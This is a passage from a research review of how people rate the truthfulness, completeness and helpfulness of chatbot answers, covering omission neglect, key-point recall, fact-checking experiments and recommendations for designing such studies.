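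The missing half strongly affected their recommendations. Of those who read the full article, 55% recommended a merger, compared with about 88% of those who saw only the arguments for it and 23% of those who saw only the arguments against. People with partial information were also more confident in their recommendation (0.71 compared with 0.65), perhaps because all the arguments they saw supported the same choice.

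Half of the people with a partial article then read a second one containing the other side's arguments. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that the overall share favouring a merger was similar to that in the full-information group. They could use the missing arguments once they had them, although they hadn't noticed that anything was missing. The school was imaginary and participants couldn't find out more, whereas a chatbot user can ask another question if something prompts them to.

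Consumer researchers call this failure to notice missing information "omission neglect." In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) examined how a description can contribute to it by influencing what people think matters. They had 171 students read comments about four features of a bicycle, either its cornering, comfort, frame and styling or its components, warranty, weight and ride. When asked to list the most important features of any bicycle, students named an average of 2.25 from the set they had read about and 1.23 from the other set. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed a smaller gap, naming 2.22 and 1.78, but that group is too small to show that experts avoid the problem.

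In another experiment, 98 business students read about three good features of a car and divided 100% among a list of features according to their importance. When the list contained only those three and "all other attributes", the three received 80.8%. When it named nine features as well as "all other attributes", the same three received 34.7%. Students with the longer list also rated the car much less favourably, at 0.31 versus 1.65 on a scale from −4 to 4.

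In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate how likely different causes were to keep a car from starting. When they removed some causes from the list, people gave more weight to the remaining causes instead of moving the missing share to "all other problems". A catch-all category is therefore a poor reminder of what it contains. The question "Is anything missing?" on a rating form may have the same weakness.

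In Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' remaining experiment, students overweighted a car's features when they read about that car alone, but not when they also read about a car with six different features. Similarly, chatbot users who see two replies might notice that only one mentions toxic gas.

Consumers who notice that information is missing often fill it in by inference, which makes them more confident rather than more cautious, according to *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026). A museum visitor who noticed that the chatbot did not mention closing days might conclude that there were none.

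### What experts mention

People who know a subject should be better at noticing omissions because they have their own idea of what an answer ought to contain. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. Many pairs consisted of a popular Reddit answer and one by text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

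The researchers then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from an earlier project, in which crowdworkers had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI model that consulted web pages. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific details, which they could judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

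One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. An expert preferred the model's answer because it gave hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer offered only one theory. The expert also pointed out that both answers left out genetics, a third major cause. A reader without that knowledge could have noticed by comparing the answers that one gave more causes, but not that both left out genetics.

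The numbers are weaker evidence than the example. With only 50 explanations from each group, a difference of 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance, although 36 to 20 is unlikely to be. The two groups also judged different questions and different models' answers. Crowdworkers could skip the explanation, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention any quality.

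Even experts did not agree closely on which answer was better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Picking the longer answer would have matched their choice 68% of the time. Longer answers may have contained more of what the experts thought necessary, or the experts may have liked detail, and this figure can't separate the two.

### Crowdworkers with the source document

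If crowdworkers overlook omissions because they lack a list of what belongs in the answer, a source document should help. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a news article, a question about it and an answer. The workers rated the answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information from the article. They also listed the missing sentences and explained their decision. Eight workers, chosen for their careful work, made about 12,600 judgements, with five workers judging each answer.

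The workers called 81% of the judged GPT-4 answers complete, compared with 70% of those by human experts and 33% of those by text-davinci, an older model. Overall, 67% of the judgements were "complete". The workers could therefore find omissions and describe them, which readers without the document usually can't do.

But their agreement on whether an answer was complete was only 0.33, on the same kind of scale as before. With 67% of judgements in one category, this means that two workers agreed about 70% of the time, compared with the 56% expected by chance. In one case, having the article helped several workers identify the same missing sentences, about Sherpas who might not return to their work, but the five workers still disagreed on whether the omission was major or minor.

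Wadhwa and colleagues tried to make the marks more consistent with a scoring guide from 0 to 100. An answer lost 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major aspect. GPT-4 used this guide to turn each worker's label, explanation and list of missing sentences into a score. The results were closer to the scores that three experts gave with the same guide, but the crowdworkers' agreement with each other did not improve. This makes sense if the workers disagreed about what the reader needed, which a clearer scale can't settle.

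The document also limits what counts as missing. If the article had left out an important fact, an answer could leave it out too and still count as complete by this test. For the question about mould, the workers would need a document that mentioned toxic gas.

### Counting the points an answer should contain

Key-point recall makes the standard explicit. First, one or more experts list the points that a good answer should contain, preferably before they see any answer, so that its contents don't influence the list. They then mark which points are essential, for instance because leaving them out could cause harm. Finally, someone checks whether the answer contains each point, and calculates:

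key-point recall = required points in the answer / all required points

For the mould question, an expert might list five points: dilute the bleach, leave it for ten minutes, rinse the tiles, open a window, and never combine bleach with another cleaner. The last two are essential. The first reply contains the first three points, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.6. The second reply says to dilute the bleach, leave it for ten minutes, and never combine it with another cleaner, so its recall is also 0.6. On the essential points alone, the first reply scores 0 out of 2 and the second scores 1 out of 2. The brush's material doesn't affect either score because the expert did not list it.

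The checker still has to use judgement. The phrase "make sure there is fresh air" probably matches the point about the window, but "be careful with bleach" is too vague to match the warning. A reply that recommends leaving the bleach for ten hours should not get credit for mentioning a waiting time. Two people can match the points separately to show how often such decisions differ. They can also write the lists separately to show whether they disagree about what belongs in the answer.

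HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a broader form of this method. Doctors write criteria for each conversation (*Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support*, 2026), and scores on groups of criteria run from 0 to 1. The completeness criteria test whether a reply includes all essential and relevant information, since even an accurate reply may leave out key steps, risks or next actions (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *RubricsTree* (2026) adds that the reply must address every part of the user's question. The completeness score therefore depends on both covering the question and including facts the user may not have known to ask for, not on detail alone.

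HealthBench assigns each criterion to only one group, so its completeness score doesn't include every omission. A reply that should have asked the user for more information loses points under context awareness, and one that fails to mention that the evidence is uncertain loses them under accuracy. A researcher who compared users' completeness ratings with that score alone would miss some omissions.

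Recall is easier to calculate when a question has a definite set of correct answers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) built 3,600 such questions for *DEEPAMBIGQA* from Wikipedia and its linked database, Wikidata. One example is "Which actors from the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award?" Several films have that title, so a complete answer has to cover the cast of each. Half of the questions contain an ambiguous name like this. The other half have only one reading but still average nearly nine correct answers.

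The researchers gave ten models a tool for searching Wikipedia. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, did best. Precision is the share of the answers a model listed that were correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that it listed.

| Questions | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.93 | 0.71 | 21% |
| Ambiguous name | 0.91 | 0.48 | 13% |

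On the ambiguous questions, about nine in ten of the names GPT-5 listed were correct, so a user who checked them all might reasonably have concluded that the answer was good. The check would not have revealed that the list contained only about half of the correct names. In 71% of GPT-5's failures, its searches had not found all the necessary information, so even the model had no record of some of the missing names. Asking GPT-5 to work out the question's possible meanings before searching raised recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13.

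Part of the shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. Annotators who checked a sample judged about 91% to 92% of the key's answers correct, and a model's measured recall falls even when the answer it leaves out is wrong. Ji and colleagues also designed the questions to be hard, so the recall of 0.48 doesn't describe ordinary chatbot answers, and newer models may do better.

### Longer answers and false statements

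The simplest way to raise recall is to write more, but a longer answer has more room for errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each text into individual facts and compared them with Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support. On a sample of 786 facts, the checker agreed with the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time.

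Factual precision, the share of facts with support, fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The number of unsupported facts grows much faster than their share. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, and the unsupported share rises from 5.5% to 9.5%, it contains nearly nine times as many unsupported facts.

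Zhao and colleagues tested whether one error leads to others by putting a false fact, such as a wrong date of birth, in the first sentence of a biography and having GPT-4o continue. The rest was about as accurate as when the first sentence was true (91.2% compared with 90.8%). Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. The researchers conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and has to use less reliable ones as it continues.

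The length of an answer complicates ratings of its completeness. Readers can see that an answer is long, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people are more confident an answer is right when its explanation is longer. But after a certain length, the additional sentences may contain few points the reader needs and more errors the reader can't see. Zhao and colleagues measured only precision, so their results don't show at what length this happens.

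A combined score can make the trade-off visible. The usual one is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An answer with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. Calculated from GPT-5's average precision and recall on the questions about lists, F1 is 0.81 when the question has one reading and 0.63 when it contains an ambiguous name.

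For a prose answer, precision can be the share of its statements that are true, and recall can be key-point recall. Suppose that experts list ten points for a guide to using bleach at home, and a chatbot writes three versions:

| Version | True statements | Required points covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Longer | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
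| Padded | 34 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The longer version scores much better than the short one because it covers twice as many required points. The padded version covers no more of them and adds four false statements, so its score falls. A reader who judges completeness by the amount of detail might still rate the padded version highest.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the reader. If one of the longer version's two false statements is that bleach is safe to mix with vinegar, the short version is the better guide despite its lower score. Likewise, leaving out a tip about brushes lowers recall as much as leaving out a warning about toxic gas, if both are on the list. Reporting precision, recall and the recall of essential points next to F1 shows which kind of fault an answer has.

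## What changes when users check an answer or learn the truth

Researchers can ask for a rating at three points: before the user has checked anything, after the user has seen some evidence, and after the user has learned whether the answer was right. A thumbs-up button usually collects the first kind. Ratings can change a great deal between these points. When Liang and colleagues let shoppers learn whether their purchase met the requirement, the mean rating of one chatbot fell by more than a point. That experiment skipped the second point, so it doesn't show how evidence alone would have changed the rating.

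### Search results next to the answer

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had evidence with people who had none. In August 2024, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 were given 54 general questions. For each question, the models wrote a genuine answer, an answer with a minor error and an answer with a major error, as in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Each of the 560 American participants read three answers of each kind, so two-thirds of the answers they read contained an error.

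One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to search for themselves, starting from a prefilled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of what they found. All three groups rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 and evaluated the model at the end.

| Group | Genuine | Minor error | Major error | Overall evaluation of the model |
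|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Without search results, genuine answers scored 0.32 points higher than answers with minor errors. Search results roughly doubled the difference, to 0.62 points when they were supplied and 0.74 when participants searched for themselves. Answers with minor errors still scored above the middle of the scale, even though about 91% of the searches in both groups turned up at least one correct answer. Some participants probably overlooked the correction. Others may have thought an answer with one small mistake deserved a 3 or a 4, which is a reasonable use of a five-point scale.

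Only people who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher than the group without search results did. The two sets of search results were equally relevant and correct, so their quality can't explain this. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when a system uses it to confirm its own answer. Or people may read a page more closely when they have opened it themselves, but closer reading should also have lowered their ratings of false answers, and the two search groups rated those about the same.

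The overall evaluation fell by about 0.2 points in both search groups. Because it averaged ratings for competence, reliability, likability, helpfulness and willingness to use the model again, the experiment doesn't show how much perceived helpfulness changed. The fall could mean a drop of 0.2 on all five ratings, or a full point on reliability and nothing on the other four. The ratings were closely related across participants, so the second is unlikely, but helpfulness could still have fallen much less than reliability.

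Even so, the result is awkward for developers, because a feature that helps people notice errors can lower their opinion of the product. The size of the drop probably depends on how often the model is wrong. The model in this study gave false answers two times out of three, and a search that mostly confirmed a model's answers might improve its rating. Nahar and colleagues also point out that the extra reading may have annoyed participants who had no personal interest in the answers.

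### A wrong explanation can outweigh the evidence

A user can check a claim by interpreting search results, or avoid that work by asking a language model whether the claim is true. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool readers.

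The crowdworkers were in five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim. The third saw a short explanation in which GPT-3.5 labeled the claim true or false. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its single explanations gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims.

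Overall, people judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much quicker, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation had the right verdict:

| What people saw | Correct judgements when the explanation was right | Correct judgements when the explanation was wrong |
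|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. When describing how they decided, they often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on claims with a wrong explanation as on those with a right one, so the errors don't seem to have slowed them down.

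The people who did reject a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim, worded indirectly, was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then gave the same places of death and burial. Readers can catch such a contradiction without outside knowledge, but they can't detect a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

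When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it with the paragraphs judged only 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw the paragraphs alone. People given both were evidently reading the paragraphs, since they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, and most said they had based their decisions on them. With 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. But there is no sign that the paragraphs cancelled out the wrong explanation, even though they often contained the evidence it got wrong. One plausible reason is that readers who already have a verdict look for sentences that fit it.

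Showing people arguments for both sides protected them better against wrong verdicts than showing a single explanation, but made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could argue persuasively for a false claim by inventing facts. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument in favour repeated that he was third, when he was fifth.

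The table also gives a rough idea of how good a model must be before its explanations are worth more than the paragraphs. If p is the share of explanations that are right, people with explanations should judge more claims correctly when:

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

Explanations help people more than paragraphs do when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was only slightly above that level, which is why the two methods came out nearly even. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. Newer models may well reach that level on such claims, so Si and colleagues' finding that explanations offer no overall advantage probably doesn't apply to them. Each wrong explanation may still be as dangerous, though. If the few remaining errors were so well argued that readers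 caught none of them, average accuracy would still be 83%, so the problem wouldn't show up in the average.

### Who checks

In these two experiments, the researchers either supplied the evidence or told people to look for it, but ordinary users have to decide for themselves whether to check. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American chatbot users whether they verify answers. About 95% said they did some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. They said they usually looked online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false, a habit that would miss plausible errors such as the museum's wrong opening year.

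People may describe their own behavior too favorably, so records of what they did are better evidence. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 people opened while they answered six factual questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed its answer to each question and was right on three of the six. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a web search, or use any other source.

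Most participants either always checked or never did: 82 people opened a website that was not an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether someone opened another source, which makes sense if users can't tell from the text which answers are wrong.

Trust in chatbots was the clearest predictor of checking, and people who trusted them more were less likely to consult outside sources. In the regressions, one standard deviation more trust goes with a rise from a 50% to a 63% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and a fall from 50% to 41% when it was wrong. Believing that a question was too hard for the chatbot had a larger effect in the opposite direction. It would lower a 50% chance to 18% when the chatbot was right and raise it to 71% when it was wrong.

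Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, so these figures don't show that trust caused the mistakes. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in an error might have reported less trust because of it. The sample was also unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install tracking software. The shares of people who always or never check could be quite different among the public.

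Surprisingly, people who opened a larger number of ordinary websites did not answer more questions correctly. The choice of questions probably explains why this differs from *Catch Me if You Search*. Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote questions on which sources conflict. One asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly call the elephants the first. A participant whose chatbot said "elephants" could look it up and find sources that agreed. In *Catch Me if You Search*, nine out of ten searches turned up a correct answer.

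People who consulted other AI tools answered more questions correctly, but participants were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI sources than they usually did. The higher accuracy may therefore come from other differences between people who use several AI tools and people who don't. This is a reason to doubt Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that users verify a chatbot's answer by consulting other AI tools.

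The chatbot's tone had a smaller and less certain effect. Half of the participants used a version with emojis and enthusiastic phrases, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants who used the neutral version. But their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower, and they were no less likely to check the answers.

### Learning that the answer was right or wrong

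Warren and colleagues ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw one chatbot exchange, rated it, and then learned whether the answer was correct. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it both before and after learning this, but they rated the answer's accuracy only before.

The table shows the difference between ratings of correct and incorrect answers in standard deviations (d). It also shows the chance that someone who saw a correct answer gave a higher rating than someone who saw an incorrect one, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

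| Judgement | d before | Chance before | d after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 0.161 | 55% | not asked | not asked |
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.084 | 52% | 1.935 | 91% |
| Overall impression | 0.115 | 53% | 2.395 | 95% |

Before participants learned the truth, their trust in the chatbot was almost unrelated to whether its answer was right. Afterwards, trust ratings for right and wrong answers barely overlapped. Most of the change came from participants who learned that the answer was wrong. Among those who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Most participants had presumably believed the answer already, so confirmation gave them little new information.

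The size of the effect may partly reflect how Warren and colleagues worded their question. It began with "Knowing that the response was" correct or incorrect, which encourages people to base their rating on that fact. Participants also received a single verdict on the whole answer. One incorrect answer told people to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight, but gave a correct temperature range. A user who found one mistake in a long, otherwise correct reply might lower the rating far less.

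The experiment mainly tested ways of showing how reliable an answer is. Some participants saw the chatbot's answer alone. Others also saw a label for high or low confidence, the same message in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. The type of indicator made small differences at first. The largest was in overall impression, between source icons and the speech bubble (d = 0.2). Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type no longer mattered.

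More troublingly, the level of confidence shown affected participants' belief in an answer as much as its correctness did. Participants who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. In the same groups, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The indicators carried no information about accuracy, because Warren and colleagues had paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike. In earlier interviews with eight users, one had said she would take high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

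Trust also fell slightly more among people who had seen high confidence. The researchers suggest that a confident mistake breaks an expectation that the indicator created. Part of the difference may only reflect that high confidence had raised these people's initial ratings.

### Caution about medical answers

The experiment covered gardening, physics and medicine. Before participants learned the truth, the topic affected their ratings about as much as correctness did, or more. They trusted gardening answers most, then physics, then medicine (d = 0.254 between gardening and medicine). Afterwards, correctness affected ratings far more than topic did. Participants trusted gardening and physics answers equally but still trusted medical answers slightly less, even though the verdicts were the same in all three topics.

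Caution about medicine is sensible, but it didn't help people find the error. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, the difference in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers did not vary significantly by topic. They gave lower accuracy ratings to both the correct and incorrect doses of labetalol. They also weren't noticeably better at spotting the physics error, which a reader could catch with one formula from school.

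Participants rated the physics answers most helpful for evaluating accuracy (3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for gardening and 3.31 for medicine). These answers showed each step of the calculation, which probably made them seem easy to check, whether or not anyone followed the steps.

A developer who compared average ratings across topics could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Physics answers averaged 3.75 for perceived accuracy and medical answers 3.60. If the effects of topic and correctness add up, a wrong physics answer would score about 3.67, nearly the same as a correct medical answer at about 3.68.

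### Assistants that are wrong every time

Warren's participants learned the truth about one answer from a chatbot they had never met. People who use the same assistant for months might gradually learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

The researchers use "helpful" in an unusual sense, to describe checked accuracy, which they set themselves. A helpful assistant argued for the correct answer every time, an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer every time, and a mixed one was right half of the time. Someone could find an unhelpful assistant clear, friendly and relevant, and give it full marks for perceived helpfulness.

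Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47% right, about as many as they would by guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The first four conversations established the assistant's track record, and the fifth tested the effect of that record. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

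| | Followed the helpful assistant | Followed the unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to resist the assistant that kept misleading them. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues consider the two assistants equally persuasive, so four wrong arguments in a row did not make people more wary. The misleading assistant sometimes struggled to defend a wrong answer coherently, but that was evidently not enough to alert them.

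Feedback mostly reduced trust. People tended to rely on the assistant from the start, and they relied on it less after it was wrong but not more after it was right. Warren and colleagues saw the same imbalance after a single answer.

An assistant with a good record can persuade users of a wrong answer. In the first experiment, which gave feedback to 123 students, some assistants that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. They persuaded people more often than chance, although only 24 participants were in this situation. Users can learn from feedback how reliable an assistant has been, which helps on average, but they still have to judge the next answer. Across the experiments, true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants already felt confident about their own answer.

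These were puzzles that people often get wrong by intuition, and the researchers told participants not to look up the answers to the initial questions. Users probably have more knowledge to judge an answer by when they ask about their own work or home. An assistant that is always wrong is also unusual, though one that makes occasional mistakes should be harder to recognize as unreliable. Feedback also varies in daily life. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, but the museum user may never learn that the opening year was wrong.

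### What an unchecked rating can mean

Warren's figures make it possible to estimate how much one unchecked rating reveals about an answer. If ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, then:

odds that the answer is right, given the rating = odds before the rating × e^(d × z)

Here z is how far the rating lies above the midpoint between the two averages, in standard deviations. For perceived accuracy, d was 0.161, so a rating one standard deviation above the midpoint multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 1.17. If half of a chatbot's answers are right, such a rating raises the chance that this one is right from 50% to 54%. If 90% are right, the chance rises to about 91%. Where readers know the subject or the errors are glaring, d will be larger and a rating will be stronger evidence of whether the answer is right.

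A user's truthfulness rating can be good evidence of what the user will do next. In Yazan's experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside sources, so a top rating for truthfulness may mean that an error would go unnoticed. Developers could compare these ratings with a competent check of the same answers to find the ones people believe too readily.

An early rating is more informative for helpfulness, because the user can already tell whether the reply addressed the question and was easy to follow, even if they can only guess whether the advice will work.

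A later rating can reflect irritation at having been misled, the effort of checking, and mistakes in the evidence itself, as with the web pages about elephants, so it is not simply a corrected version of the first. A user who learns that one detail was wrong may also mark down advice that still solved their problem. A drop in the helpfulness rating after the reveal could therefore mean that the answer failed the user, or only that the user no longer likes the chatbot. Researchers can measure the size of the change by asking the same people before and after, as Warren and colleagues did for trust, but to distinguish these two explanations they must ask separately whether the answer served its purpose.

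## How to design a study that measures the gap

Researchers need separate ratings of the same answer's truthfulness, completeness and helpfulness to measure the gap between them. To compare those ratings with the facts, they also need to know which of the answer's statements are false and what it leaves out. Most experiments have collected only part of this information. For example, Huang's experiment had no medical check of the answers, and Wen's asked people only how likely each answer was to be right.

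### Choosing the answers

Planting an error in an answer is the surest way to know what is wrong with it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three facts, such as a number, name or date, in one answer from each pair and tried to leave the style alone. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, one answer gives the tower eight storeys and the other nine.

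They corrected errors in the other answer only when they noticed them, so they could say only that it was probably more accurate. The two answers also differed in wording, so a reader might have preferred one for its style. A stricter method is to check one answer completely, then plant an error in a copy of it, so that the error is the only difference.

The same method works for omissions. Researchers can start from a checked answer that contains every point the user needs and delete one. A shorter answer can itself lower readers' confidence, so researchers should replace the deleted sentence with a true but unneeded one. In the museum reply, a remark about the café could replace the warning about Mondays.

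*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) used real conversations to study natural errors, those that models make by themselves. The researchers selected 400 conversations from a public collection of a million chats dating from April to August 2023. Each had two questions and two answers, and annotators judged all 800 answers.

The study found hallucinations in 251 answers, or 31.4%, but its definition covered more than factual errors. Of those answers, 157 (about 20% of all answers) conflicted with the facts, 85 conflicted with the user's request, and 9 were inconsistent with themselves or the conversation. Hallucination rates were highest for mathematics and numbers and for dates and times, both at 60%.

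These rates come from 25 models that people used in 2023, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, especially in arithmetic. Ren and colleagues also left out stories, computer code and conversations in languages other than English. The figures are still useful for estimating how many answers researchers must check to collect natural errors. To find 100 answers with a factual error, they must check about 500 if 20% of answers contain one, or about 2,000 if only 5% do.

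A sensible compromise is to use planted errors for the main measurements and a smaller set of natural errors to test whether readers miss natural errors about as often as planted ones. For example, researchers could prepare 40 questions, each with an unaltered answer, a version with a false statement and a version with an omission. Each of 400 participants would read 12 answers to different questions: six unaltered, three with a false statement and three with an omission. Each unaltered answer would then get 60 sets of ratings and each altered one would get 30. The number of questions matters as much as the number of participants, because with only a few questions, as in Denecke and Gabarron's study, the topics can distort the results.

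In this design only a quarter of the answers contain a false statement, which gives participants less reason to become suspicious than in Nahar's experiments. The share of false answers also affects how overconfident people appear. Someone who expects 80% of a chatbot's answers to be right will look well calibrated if 80% of the study's answers are right, and overconfident if only half are. Researchers should therefore report the share, and not treat average overconfidence in a study with planted errors as a measure of overconfidence in everyday use.

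### Checking the answers claim by claim

Unaltered answers need checking too, because the model may have made its own errors. People can follow the same steps as the fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues built for AI judges. The tool splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each to make sense by itself, and searches the web for support. For example, the rewriting step turns "It is a ten-minute walk" into "The museum is a ten-minute walk from the station".

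People agree more closely when they judge small pieces of a text than when they score the whole text. In *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), experienced freelancers judged whether 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles were faithful to their sources. Some raters gave each summary an overall score, while others marked every clause as supported or not, and the researchers averaged those marks into a score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters of the same summary averaged 14.0 for the overall scores and 7.8 for the clause-based scores.

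Some of this improvement occurs because averaging many yes-or-no marks reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Raters also don't have to agree on what a score of 70 means. But averaging gives every clause the same weight, so the checkers should separately mark any claim that could cause harm if false.

Krishna and colleagues also tested a way to save work. When raters judged a random half of the clauses, they ranked the summaries much as they had when judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89). This method is unsuitable for a study that measures whether an answer contains any error, because the only error might be in the unchecked half.

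Two experts should check every claim separately and record whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. They should note the source and the date, because prices and opening hours change. They should not know which answers the researchers altered or who wrote each one, because knowing the source seems to have lowered physicians' marks in Shekar's study. To measure completeness, the experts should also list the points for key-point recall.

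Careful experts will still disagree. One might accept the museum reply's statement that the museum is "open from ten to five", while another rejects it because the museum is closed on Mondays. Ren and colleagues had three annotators label the first 200 conversations, and the annotators agreed only moderately (0.59) on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The lead annotator settled the disputes, and a single annotator labelled the other 200 conversations, so the rate of 31.4% depends partly on one person's judgement. A third expert can settle disputes, but researchers should keep the original labels and repeat the analysis without the disputed claims. If the results change much, the measured gap may partly reflect disagreement among experts.

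### Who should check and who should rate

Krishna and colleagues altered half of the clauses in summaries of stories, for instance by adding a negation or swapping one character for another, and then tested possible raters on them. Crowdworkers with good records judged 62% of the clauses correctly, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Agreement was 0.15 among the crowdworkers and 0.71 among the freelancers.

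Someone who called every clause correct would score 50% without finding any errors, so these percentages don't measure the share of errors found, and 62% is close to the result of not checking. The raters had the story in front of them and needed no outside knowledge, so the difference probably reflects careful reading, and perhaps pay and selection as well. The 90% figure may cover only the six freelancers the researchers later hired, out of nine who took the test.

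Crowdworkers like these shouldn't decide which answers are true, but they may still be suitable participants, since a study of what ordinary readers believe needs people who read the way ordinary readers do. A few questions that anyone who read the answer could get right will help to identify participants who clicked through carelessly.

Findeis and colleagues had three non-experts choose the better answer in each of their pairs. When the annotators did not call a tie, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50% here too, but the figure can't be compared directly with Krishna's because those annotators judged single clauses instead of choosing between two answers.

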